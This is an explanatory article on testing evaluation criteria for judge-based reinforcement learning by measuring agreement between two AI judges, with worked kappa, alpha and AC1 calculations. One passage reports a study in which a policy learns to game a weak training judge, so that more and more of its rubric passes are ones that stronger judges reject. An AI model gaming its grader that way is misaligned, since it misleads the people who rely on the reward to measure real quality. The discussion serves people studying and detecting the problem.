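# Agreement between AI judges as a test of whether evaluation criteria are fit to train on

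## The test and the reasoning behind it

Developers increasingly train language models on grades given by other language models. A developer writes criteria for a good response, a second model grades each response against them, and a training algorithm makes responses like the better-graded ones more likely. The method suits tasks where no program can check the answer, such as medical advice or essay writing. The grades depend heavily on how the criteria are worded, because the grading model can interpret an ambiguous criterion in more than one way.

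One easy way to check evaluation criteria is to have two independent models apply them to the same responses and count how often the models agree. Frequent disagreement suggests the criteria may be unfit to train on, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else could have caused the disagreement.

### From verdicts to a reward

The judge is the model that grades responses. A criterion is one written requirement, and a rubric is a list of criteria. A verdict is the judge's answer on one response under one criterion, such as pass or fail. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes two forms of rubric. A holistic rubric yields one overall score, and an analytic rubric yields a separate score for each criterion. Separate scores make a good impression on one point less likely to affect the score on another. They also let a developer test one criterion at a time, whereas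 overall scores of 6 and 8 out of 10 from two judges don't show what the judges disagree about.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out a recipe that many later studies build on. For each of some 40,000 prompts in medicine and science, a strong model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, working from a reference answer. The model in training, which the field calls the policy, produced 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In the variant that scores criteria one by one, the reward for a response is the weight of the criteria it passes, divided by the weight of all the criteria. (A variant in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating did somewhat better overall, at the price of hiding the separate verdicts.)

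An invented example shows the arithmetic. The prompt is "Why does ice float?", and the rubric has three criteria: the response states that water expands when it freezes (weight 1.0), it suits a beginner (0.7), and it gives an everyday example (0.3). Judge A gives these verdicts on four responses:

| Response | Water expands (1.0) | Suits a beginner (0.7) | Everyday example (0.3) | Reward | Reward minus average |
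|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | fail | 0.85 | +0.35 |
| 2 | pass | fail | pass | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| 3 | fail | pass | fail | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| 4 | fail | fail | pass | 0.15 | −0.35 |

The average reward is 0.50. The usual training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts that average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. It then makes the policy more likely to produce responses like 1 and 2 and less likely to produce responses like 3 and 4. Only the comparison within the group matters, so the policy learns nothing from four responses that all score 0.9.

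Judge B now scores the same four responses. Judge A took "suits a beginner" to mean introducing the ideas a newcomer lacks, such as density. Judge B takes it to mean avoiding technical words. Response 1 introduces density and hydrogen bonds and defines both, so Judge A passes it and Judge B fails it. Response 2 keeps to plain words and never mentions density, so the verdicts are reversed. The judges agree on everything else. Judge B's rewards are 0.50, 1.00, 0.35 and 0.15, which still average 0.50. But response 1, which got the strongest upward push under Judge A, now gets none because its reward equals the average, and response 2 is the only one above average.

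"Suits a beginner" is an ambiguous criterion here because it has two or more reasonable readings that give different verdicts. A coherent criterion has one reading that competent judges can find and apply consistently. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the wording can matter. One of its sample criteria names the fact to look for, that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, and a judge can check for it by reading the response. Another asks for a scientifically accurate explanation of the expansion. The judge must then also decide what counts as accurate, and two judges may decide differently.

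### Narrow rubrics and broad documents

Rubrics of this sort apply to a single prompt. The other main setting is a general document that covers every prompt. This can be a constitution, which is a list of principles, or a model specification, which is a longer text in which a company sets out how its models should behave. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, uses such a list in training. First, a copy of the model criticises responses in light of a randomly chosen principle, the model rewrites them, and the developer trains on the rewrites. Then a judge is given pairs of responses with one randomly chosen principle and picks the response that fits it better. Those choices provide the signal for reinforcement learning.

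Principles in these documents are broad. One, for example, favours the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run". He et al. rewrote 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution as single requirements and gave them to five AI judges. On 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. Unanimity is a demanding standard, since one dissenter is enough to break it. Still, for the rule that a response should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one judge dissented in more than 85 percent of conversations.

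Judges also disagree when they apply a whole document. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three judges the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked whether responses to scenarios that set one value against another complied with it. Each pair of judges agreed about 70 percent of the time, and the researchers attributed much of the disagreement to different readings of the text. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls the latitude that such texts leave "alignment discretion". When principles conflict or do not settle a case, the person or model labeling the responses decides.

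### The argument from disagreement

If a criterion has one reading that competent judges can find and apply, and these judges are competent and steady, they will mostly agree. They do not mostly agree, so either the criterion has no such reading or the judges are not competent and steady.

Two judges who interpret a criterion the same way can still disagree because they make mistakes in applying it. If each applies it correctly 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82 percent of pass-or-fail verdicts.

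He and colleagues make nearly the same argument. They call an interpreter reasonable if its reading relies on the text, has legal or practical support, and is free of contradiction. They infer that the rules, or the permitted ways of reading them, are probably under-specified if reasonable interpreters reach widely different conclusions. Because their definition requires interpreters to be competent, only the rule or the instructions for reading it can be at fault. Actual judges may not be competent, and in their experiments He and colleagues simply use five models as stand-ins for reasonable interpreters.

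Low agreement is evidence against a criterion but not proof, because judges also go wrong for reasons other than the wording. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 5.5 about a response that encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin. The model found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when given the whole Model Spec, which includes the same rule. Clearer rulesets reduced this kind of inconsistency, so wording contributes to it, but in this case the verdict changed even though the text of the rule was identical.

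Low agreement is stronger evidence that a criterion is ambiguous when the judges are careful, because careful judges disagree less often about coherent criteria. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of draft criteria are ambiguous and that 80 percent of those show low agreement. If careless judges also produce low agreement on 20 percent of the coherent criteria, a criterion with low agreement has a 63 percent chance of being ambiguous. If better judges reduce that 20 percent to 5 percent, the chance rises to 87 percent.

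The choice of responses also matters, because almost any concept has borderline cases, and a sample full of them will split good judges even under a sound criterion. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) treats every preference label as a small act of interpretation, because a principle such as "avoid harm" does not settle in advance how to make trade-offs. On that view, coherence is a matter of degree, and broad principles inevitably lead to some disagreement. He and colleagues accept that lawmakers sometimes have good reason to choose a broad standard over a rigid rule, but they worry that Constitutional AI has nothing comparable to the appeals and precedent that courts use to keep broad standards in check.

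Coherent criteria and good judges produce agreement, but agreement does not prove that the criteria are coherent or the judges good. Two judges may share a misreading, and agreement between similar judges is weak evidence that either is right. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends discounting judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Judges can also agree because the responses do not differ on the criteria. Zhang and colleagues give a case in *QUBRIC* where a careless rewrite turned a question about testosterone into one about a figure from a particular guideline. All four sampled responses failed all six criteria, so a judge that fails everything would match those verdicts perfectly, whatever the criteria meant.

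### Why the fault costs more in training

An ambiguous criterion does limited harm when its scores are only reported. The scores come out noisy or somewhat skewed, but averaging over many responses removes part of the noise, and a sceptical reader can discount the rest. Reporting the scores also leaves the model unchanged, whereas training on the verdicts changes it.

Part of the damage is noise. When the responses in a group do equally well on every other criterion, the ambiguous one alone determines which of them score above average, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales even a small gap up to the size of a large one. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that an unstable judge also adds noise to the reward, however accurate it is. The judge in that study was very stable, with its verdicts on the rubric agreeing at a rate of 0.983 over ten evaluations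 of each of ten fixed solutions.

A judge that consistently applies its own reading of a criterion causes a different problem. The effect of that reading doesn't average out across verdicts, so the policy learns it. Over thousands of prompts, Judge A would train a model that defines its terms and Judge B would train one that avoids them, even though both judges used the same sentence in the same rubric. He and colleagues expect the same of constitutions, where identical rules may produce differently aligned systems if the base models differ.

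The most direct evidence comes from *Judging the Judges* (2026), in which Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained one small model on the same medical rubrics under five different judges. The resulting policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, against 0.257 for the untrained model. The choice of judge therefore changed the score by up to 0.043, while training added between 0.039 and 0.082. Ambiguous criteria are one possible cause, but the judges also differed in how much they encouraged long answers. Each judge gave one rating for the whole rubric, so the differences can't be traced to particular criteria. Zhang and colleagues, whose *QUBRIC* criteria spell out what to look for, saw essentially no change in the policy when they switched to a smaller judge. This may be because clear criteria leave the judge less to decide.

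Training can also make a judge's errors more common. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked at criteria that a policy had just begun to pass according to its training judge, and measured the share of those passes that a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute these cases to the judge, but the wording of the criteria probably contributed too. A common error was to accept half of a two-part requirement, and a developer can split such a requirement into two criteria. Some training methods, such as *RAR^2* (2026), now drop criteria that prove unreliable.

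### An older test from content analysis

Researchers tested written instructions this way long before language models existed. In content analysis, a social science method, they sort texts such as interviews or news articles into categories defined by a code book. Several readers, known as coders, apply the same instructions independently, and the researchers check how often they agree before relying on the data. Researchers have long measured this with kappa and alpha, two statistics that correct agreement for chance. The code book corresponds to the criterion and the coders to the judges. As with judges, poor agreement may mean that the instructions are bad or that the people applying them are. An advantage of human coders is that researchers can ask them why they differed and train them together. A judge model will also produce reasons on request, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that these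 are rationalisations after the fact.

People who design tests and questionnaires distinguish reliability, which is whether repeated or separate measurements match, from validity, which is whether they measure the intended thing. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) gives the example of a ten-word spelling test. Different markers would give a student the same score, but that score would reveal little about how well the student writes.

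Agreement between judges bears on reliability. A requirement that every response run to at least 500 words would do very well on the test, but it would train a policy to pad. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) make the standard point that validity requires reliability, but reliability does not guarantee validity. They also object that agreement rates mix up the quality of the rubric and the judge. They found that 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts gave more weight to the criteria a panel of simulated experts considered less essential. Two judges could agree on every verdict under those rubrics without exposing the problem with the weights.

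## Running the comparison and calculating agreement beyond chance

If the two judges get different instructions, or one sees the other's answer, the agreement rate depends more on how the comparison was set up than on the criterion.

### Collecting the verdicts

The comparison should use responses from the policy that the criterion will help to train, with several responses to each prompt, because the training judge will have to score responses like these. A criterion that is easy to apply to polished answers from a strong model may be hard to apply to rambling answers from a small one. The policy also changes during training, so an early sample goes out of date. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* compared its judge with human annotators on 100 responses spread evenly over training steps 20 to 200, ten from each checkpoint. The judge and the annotators agreed on 89.3 percent of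 664 verdicts. A developer who tests a criterion before training has no later checkpoints to sample, but can repeat the test once they exist.

A random sample may include few borderline responses, which are mostly where competing readings of a criterion lead to different verdicts. The developer can usefully add some, such as responses that only half meet the criterion. For "suits a beginner", one could be an answer in plain words that never mentions density. The developer should label the added responses and count them separately, because otherwise the agreement rate depends on how many hard cases were added. Deliberate selection also brings in rare outcomes. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how well models clarify vague or inconsistent scientific problems, checked its judges on 80 cases balanced across four fields and four kinds of outcome.

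Both judges should receive the same text: the prompt, the response, the criterion, any reference answer and the instructions, in the wording the training judge will get. Otherwise they may disagree because their instructions differ. The judges should run in separate calls with no shared conversation, so that neither sees the other's verdict or reasons. If one judge defers to the other, their agreement is not evidence about the criterion. Using models from different developers also helps, though they can still share errors. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) used five judges from five companies to sort 6,675 requests for malicious code by whether they asked for a working program or for knowledge.

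Each call should cover only one criterion, which is the rule in Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric*. Otherwise, two judges that both favor a response overall might pass it on every criterion, and so appear to agree about an ambiguous one. Separate calls add up, since ten criteria, 200 responses and two judges require 4,000 calls, or 12,000 if each question is asked three times.

A developer has good reason to depart from the rule only if the training judge will read the whole rubric at once, because its verdicts may then differ from those it gives on each criterion alone, as in the melatonin case above. The developer can then test the wording with separate calls and rerun part of the sample in the training format.

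The form of the verdict also affects the result. Pass or fail is the simplest form to analyse, and it matches rewards that add up the criteria passed. An ordered scale, such as 1 to 5, keeps more detail, but judges often give mostly the same few scores, and they can disagree about where a 3 ends and a 4 begins even when they agree about everything else. On four such scales in *Autorubric*'s chatbot test, the judge matched the reference label exactly in 38 to 58 percent of cases and came within one step in 85 to 93 percent. Rao and Callison-Burch encourage developers to describe each level clearly if they need a scale.

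Pairwise choices, in which the judge picks the better of two responses, suit training methods that learn from comparisons, but judges can favour a response because it comes first or second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs in both orders. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, favoured the same position in about 69 percent of comparisons. Two judges with the same position bias would often agree under any criterion, so each judge needs to see every pair in both orders. *Autorubric* shuffles the order of answer options for a similar reason.

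Allowing "cannot tell" spares a judge from guessing. But the label can mean either that the response lacks the information needed to check the criterion or that the criterion allows more than one verdict, and this test needs to distinguish the two. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* criticises the common practice of making raters choose one rating when the criteria allow several reasonable ones. A judge that recognises both readings of "suits a beginner" but has to answer pass or fail will pick one, and the verdict won't show that doubt. Separate labels, such as "not enough information" and "depends on the reading", would record it.

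The next step is to check that every output contains a verdict a program can read, and to count the outputs that fail to parse. This is easier if the prompt asks for a fixed format, with the verdict in its own field and a sentence or two of reasons beside it. The failures may not be random. Young and Moody calculated their panel's agreement on 6,552 prompts because one judge's provider had blocked the other 123, 1.8 percent of the total, under its content policy. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models, partly because long reasoning can use up the output limit before the verdict appears. A script that records missing verdicts as fails can create false disagreements when one judge's verdict is missing and false agreements when both are.

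Finally, the developer should repeat each call at least three times, which Norman and colleagues treat as a minimum, with caching off so that the provider cannot return a stored answer. They cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, but as little as 70 percent of the time at temperature 1. The test should use the temperature planned for training. The repeats will later help to distinguish an unsteady judge from an ambiguous criterion. When comparing judges, it is better to use single verdicts than the majority of three, unless training will also use majorities, because voting removes noise that would affect the reward in training.

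### Raw agreement, chance agreement and kappa

Suppose two judges apply "suits a beginner" to 200 responses, with these results:

| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Judge A fails | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of responses on which the judges give the same verdict. Here it is (90 + 50) / 200 = 0.70.

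The judges would agree fairly often even if neither read the responses, so 70 percent agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Judge A passes 65 percent of the responses and Judge B passes 55 percent. If each kept its pass rate but assigned passes at random, both would pass a given response with probability 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.3575, and both would fail it with probability 0.35 × 0.45 = 0.1575. The sum, 0.515, is the agreement expected by chance.

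Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) = 0.38

The same calculation can be done with counts of responses. By chance, the judges would be expected to agree on 103 of the 200 responses. They agreed on 140, which is 37 more than chance, and full agreement would have been 97 more than chance. Dividing 37 by 97 gives 0.38.

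Kappa is 1 when the judges agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. The highest kappa these two judges could have reached was 0.79, because one passed 130 responses and the other passed 110, so they had to differ on at least 20. When both judges pass half the responses, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one.

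Correcting for chance often lowers measured agreement substantially. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of AI research agents, two judges agreed on 78.5 percent of criterion verdicts, for a kappa of 0.53. Norman and colleagues compared judges with human labels. They found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by about 10 points on average on RewardBench, a benchmark where one of two responses is correct, and by 39 points on MT-Bench, where humans could also call a tie.

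Norman and colleagues report a raw agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of about 0.48 on MT-Bench, and they attribute the gap to a chance agreement of about one third. That level of chance agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, so the gap overstates the effect of chance. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because their raw figure leaves out the items that humans called a tie. Raw agreement and kappa are only comparable when they cover the same items.

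### More judges, ordered scales and missing verdicts

Several other coefficients have the same form as kappa but a different chance term. Scott's pi uses the average of the two judges' pass rates for both judges. In the example the average is 60 percent, so chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and pi is 0.375, almost the same as kappa.

Pi and kappa differ more when the judges differ more in strictness. Suppose Judge A passes 80 percent of responses, and Judge B passes half of those and no others. They agree on 60 percent of responses, which gives a kappa of 0.29 and a pi of 0.17. Kappa is higher because it takes the different pass rates as given, while pi treats them as part of the disagreement. Either choice is defensible as long as the developer also reports both pass rates.

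Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to three or more judges. Observed agreement is the share of judge pairs that agree on a response, averaged over all responses. If two of three judges pass a response and the other fails it, one of the three pairs agrees, so that response contributes one third. Chance agreement is calculated from the overall pass rate, as in Scott's pi.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. With pass-or-fail verdicts and no missing data, it barely differs from Fleiss' kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, show that alpha is higher by (1 − Fleiss' kappa) divided by the total number of verdicts. In the 200-response example, kappa is 0.375 and alpha is 0.377. But alpha can also handle missing verdicts and ordered scales. Young and Moody, who used Fleiss' kappa,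 left out all 123 prompts that one judge's provider had blocked. With alpha, they could have kept the other judges' verdicts on those prompts.

On an ordered scale, plain kappa penalizes a 4 against a 5 as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. On a five-point scale, a one-step gap counts a quarter as much as the largest possible gap with linear weights, and a sixteenth as much with quadratic weights. *SCICONVBENCH* used quadratic weights for its one ordered metric, plain kappa for its yes-or-no metrics and a rank correlation for its continuous scores.

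The weights in weighted kappa should match how the reward changes with the score. If the reward rises evenly with the score, linear weights reflect the effect of a small disagreement better than quadratic ones. If the training code converts scores to pass or fail, with a pass mark of, say, 4, then a 3 from one judge and a 4 from another is a full disagreement. The developer should then apply the pass mark first and calculate ordinary kappa on the results.

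Two judges' scores can correlate highly even when their verdicts differ. If Judge B always scores one point below Judge A, their scores correlate perfectly, but they never give the same score. That constant gap does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average, but it could change many verdicts if there is a pass mark.

Calculating both alpha and a rank correlation helps to show what judges disagree about. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, had three judges score 200 samples for each metric and reported both alpha and Spearman's rank correlation. On a metric called noise sensitivity, alpha was only 0.42. The rank correlations were nearly identical to the alphas, so the judges disagreed about which responses were better as well as how harshly to mark them. A difference in harshness alone would have left the rank correlations much higher than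 the alphas.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, five common correlation measures (Pearson's r, Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau-b, phi and the Matthews correlation coefficient) have the same value. In the 200-response example, all five are 0.39. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that listing several of them gives a false impression of independent evidence. Comparing the correlation with kappa is still useful, because kappa is never further from zero and the two are equal only when the judges have the same pass rate. When Judge B passes half of what Judge A passes, the correlation is 0.41 and kappa is 0.29.

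"Cannot tell" verdicts need a decision as well. Rao and Callison-Burch work through a table of 100 items with three possible verdicts:

| Treatment of "cannot tell" | Items counted | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the item | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Count it as a fail | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third verdict | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Leaving out items on which either judge abstains shows how well the judges agree when both give a pass or fail verdict. Counting abstentions as fails is right if an abstention will receive no reward in training. Keeping abstention as a third verdict shows whether the judges also agree about what they can assess. The abstention rate is itself useful for testing a criterion. If judges often cannot tell whether responses meet the criterion, that is evidence against it even when their remaining verdicts match.

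### When almost every response passes

Kappa depends heavily on the pass rate. Suppose two judges each pass 190 of 200 responses. They both pass 181, both fail 1, and each passes 9 that the other fails. Raw agreement is 91 percent. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is 0.005 / 0.095, or about 0.05. Now suppose each judge passes 100 of the 200. They both pass 91, both fail 91, and again each passes 9 that the other fails. Raw agreement is still 91 percent, but chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.82.

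Judges can agree on most items and still have a kappa near zero, which statisticians have known as a paradox since at least 1990. This also happens with AI judges. In four of the eight collections that Young and Moody used, more than 99 percent of the requests were for programs. Average agreement per prompt in those four ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, but Fleiss' kappa was near zero or slightly negative. Over all eight collections, the same judges with the same instructions had a kappa of 0.77. A kappa near zero on a lopsided sample therefore does not show that the instructions are bad.

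Some researchers conclude that kappa misleads. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) gives an example, modelled on a real study, in which two rheumatologists look for worsening joint damage in 46 pairs of X-rays. They agree on 38 pairs whether or not they know which X-ray came first. But kappa is 0.45 when they know the order and 0.63 when they don't, because they see worsening in 80 percent of the pairs in the first case and 37 percent in the second. A doctor who wants to know how likely a colleague is to give the same diagnosis learns little from that difference. De Vet and colleagues call raw agreement an absolute measure and kappa a relative one, since kappa relates the disagreements to how varied the sample is.

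A hypothetical pair of judges illustrates the complaint. Each gives the correct verdict 95 percent of the time, on good and bad responses alike, and their errors are independent, so they will agree on 90.5 percent of any sample. If half the responses meet the criterion, their kappa is 0.81. If 95 percent meet it, their kappa is 0.45, although neither the judges nor the criterion has changed.

The statistician K. L. Gwet attributes the problem to kappa's chance term, which is calculated as if both judges gave random verdicts on every item. Gwet instead assumes that raters are certain about some items and choose pass or fail with equal probability on the rest. The resulting coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa, but its chance term is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average pass rate. That term never exceeds 0.5, and it shrinks as the pass rate approaches 0 or 100 percent.

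AC1 is usually closer to raw agreement than kappa is. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, looked at four pairs of raters who agreed on 88 to 100 percent of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. For the three pairs that did not fully agree, kappa ranged from 0.57 to 0.74 and AC1 from 0.76 to 0.84.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that kappa behaves as it should, because high agreement is easy to reach when nearly everything passes and so should count for less. Two raters who each pass 90 percent of items must agree on at least 80 percent of them. At that minimum, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke also point out that 2 × p × (1 − p) is the probability that two independent raters with the same pass rate disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement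 with expected disagreement, and it rises as the pass rate becomes more extreme.

The two samples from the start of this discussion look like this under each measure:

| Measure | Each judge passes 95 percent | Each judge passes 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Agreement on passes | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Agreement on fails | 0.10 | 0.91 |

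For testing a criterion, Vach and Gerke have the stronger case. If every response met the criterion, two judges with a 5 percent error rate would produce almost exactly the lopsided sample. So would two judges that ignored the responses and passed 95 percent of them at random, and their AC1 would also be about 0.90. The verdicts alone can't be used to tell which explanation is right. A kappa of 0.05 fairly describes how little the sample tested, but it doesn't prove that the criterion is ambiguous. De Vet and colleagues' distinction supports the same side. They recommend a relative measure for evaluating a new classification system, where the question is whether raters can tell the categories apart, which is close to the question here.

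Their main proposal is still useful, and the last two rows of the table come from it. Agreement on passes is twice the number of joint passes, divided by all the passes that the two judges gave. Agreement on fails is calculated the same way. In the lopsided sample, when one judge fails a response, the other also fails it only one time in ten.

Those fails largely determine the criterion's effect on training. With a pass rate of 95 percent and groups of 16 responses, about 44 percent of groups would contain no fails if responses passed independently, and the criterion would have no effect on those groups. In the remaining groups, its effect depends entirely on which responses fail, and the judges hardly agree about that.

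Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in *Balanced Accuracy* by measuring each judge against known correct verdicts. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on true passes and its accuracy on true fails, so it does not depend on how common each is. Two judges' verdicts alone don't show which verdicts are correct, but a developer could write some clear passes and clear fails and use them to calculate each judge's balanced accuracy.

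Improving the sample helps more than switching to a different coefficient. The developer can add responses that should fail, such as good responses with the required element removed, until about half the sample fails. Two judges that are right 95 percent of the time would then reach a kappa of about 0.81, while two judges that pass responses at random would still have a kappa near zero. Some of the added responses should fail only narrowly, because a sample of obvious failures makes the test too easy. The original sample still better estimates how often the judges would disagree in training, at least at the start.

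Pooling verdicts across criteria can inflate kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a rubric with two criteria. The first, which 80 percent of responses meet, has a kappa of 0.9, and the second, which 5 percent meet, has a kappa of 0.2. The two kappas average 0.55, but Rao and Callison-Burch put the kappa for the pooled verdicts at about 0.85. Much of the pooled agreement is only that responses usually meet the first criterion and rarely meet the second, so each criterion needs its own kappa.

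Differences between prompts can have the same effect. If every response to some prompts meets a criterion and no response to the others does, two judges can reach a kappa of 1 without having to tell apart two responses to the same prompt. GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt, so the developer should also check agreement on prompts where some responses pass and others fail.

### What to report

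Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed 24 papers on AI judges and found that authors treated ties, invalid outputs and abstentions differently and almost never presented this as a deliberate choice. Most of the eleven items on their checklist are about giving readers enough information to recalculate the result. For a two-judge test, the most important item is the full table of counts, because raw agreement, kappa and the correlations don't show which judge is stricter. They all stay the same if the counts for the two kinds of disagreement are swapped.

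A report on the 200-response example might contain the following, with an invented set-up:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion and instructions | full text, exactly as the judges received it |
| Responses | 200 from the policy before training, four to each of 50 prompts, no borderline cases added |
| Judges | names and versions of both models, temperature 0, one criterion per call, three repeats |
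| Form of verdict | pass, fail or "cannot tell" |
| Abstentions and unreadable outputs | none |
| Counts | both pass 90, both fail 50, only A passes 40, only B passes 20 |
| Pass rates | Judge A 65 percent, Judge B 55 percent |
| Raw agreement | 0.70 |
| Chance agreement | 0.515 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 |
| Agreement on passes | 0.75 |
| Agreement on fails | 0.625 |

The developer should also report a margin of error for kappa, which they can estimate by resampling whole prompts, because verdicts on responses to the same prompt are not independent.

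Some criteria will produce no usable kappa. If both judges pass every response, chance agreement is 1 and the formula divides by zero. If only one judge passes every response, kappa is 0 no matter how often the other judge agrees. Rao and Callison-Burch advise listing such criteria with their counts and marking the coefficient as not available, instead of dropping them or entering a zero. Young and Moody similarly flag lopsided samples and report average raw agreement instead of kappa.

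It is also worth attaching the responses on which the judges disagreed (60 in this example), with both judges' verdicts and reasons. Anyone who wants to rewrite the criterion will need them to see where it was hard to apply.

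## What 50 percent agreement and other cut-offs show

Two judges guessing on pass-or-fail verdicts would agree about 50 percent of the time. Agreement that low is a bad sign for a criterion, but it doesn't prove that the judges are guessing. One may be much stricter than the other, or each may be consistently applying its own reading of the criterion. On a scale with more options, 50 percent agreement is better, though still not good.

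### The same figure on different scales

Judges are less likely to agree by chance when they have more options. If both judges use every option equally often, chance agreement is 50 percent with two options (such as pass or fail), 33 percent with three and 20 percent with five. Raw agreement of 50 percent then gives a kappa of 0 with two options, 0.25 with three and 0.375 with five.

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, reject raw agreement partly because, although full agreement has a clear meaning, no fixed percentage marks the point at which verdicts are unrelated to the things judged.

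The options raters choose from can strongly affect how often they agree. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed how two neurologists classified patient records as certain, probable, possible or doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43 percent of 149 patients from Winnipeg, a kappa of 0.21. Merging the same diagnoses into two classes, certain or probable and possible or doubtful, raises agreement to 74 percent and kappa to 0.41.

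Adding options to a scale lowers agreement only slightly when judges rarely confuse the extra options. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design, collected nine AI verdicts on each of 39,698 pairs of a response and a criterion. Average agreement between two verdicts was 94.08 percent on a two-option scale and 92.28 percent on a scale that also separated responses that contradicted the criterion from those that merely failed to meet it.

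On an ordered scale, measured agreement also depends on whether near misses earn partial credit. In Hayes and Krippendorff's worked example, five observers rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale for how competitive each made a political challenger seem. Alpha was 0.76 with partial credit and 0.48 without it.

When two judges agree on 50 percent of pass-or-fail verdicts, their kappa depends on their pass rates but always falls between −0.33 and 0.20, which is poor. Much higher raw agreement can be just as poor after correcting for chance. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges assessing material in Telugu agreed 99.19 percent of the time under one criterion, with an alpha of 0.05, and 82.84 percent of the time under another, with an alpha of 0.60.

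### Three pairs of judges that agree half the time

Suppose three pairs of judges each apply "suits a beginner" to 200 responses, with these results:

| Pair | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both fail | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Same ranking, different strictness | 60 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Different readings | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

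The guessing judges ignore the responses and pass each one with probability one half. Their verdicts would add only noise to the reward.

The judges that differ in strictness rank the responses in the same order, but Judge A passes the best 80 percent and Judge B the best 30 percent, so they disagree on the 100 responses in between. With those pass rates, they couldn't have agreed on more than 50 percent of the responses. A policy trained on either judge would learn to prefer the same kind of response, although Judge A's verdicts separate only the worst fifth from the rest.

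The two judges that read the criterion differently are each perfectly consistent. Judge A looks for the ideas a newcomer lacks, while Judge B looks for plain words, and their verdicts happen to match on half the responses.

Kappa is only slightly higher for judges that differ in strictness than for judges that guess, and alpha is no higher. Hayes and Krippendorff prefer alpha's treatment because they regard a systematic difference between observers as evidence of unreliability. But when a reward only compares responses with one another, alpha fails to show that the judges agree completely about which responses are better.

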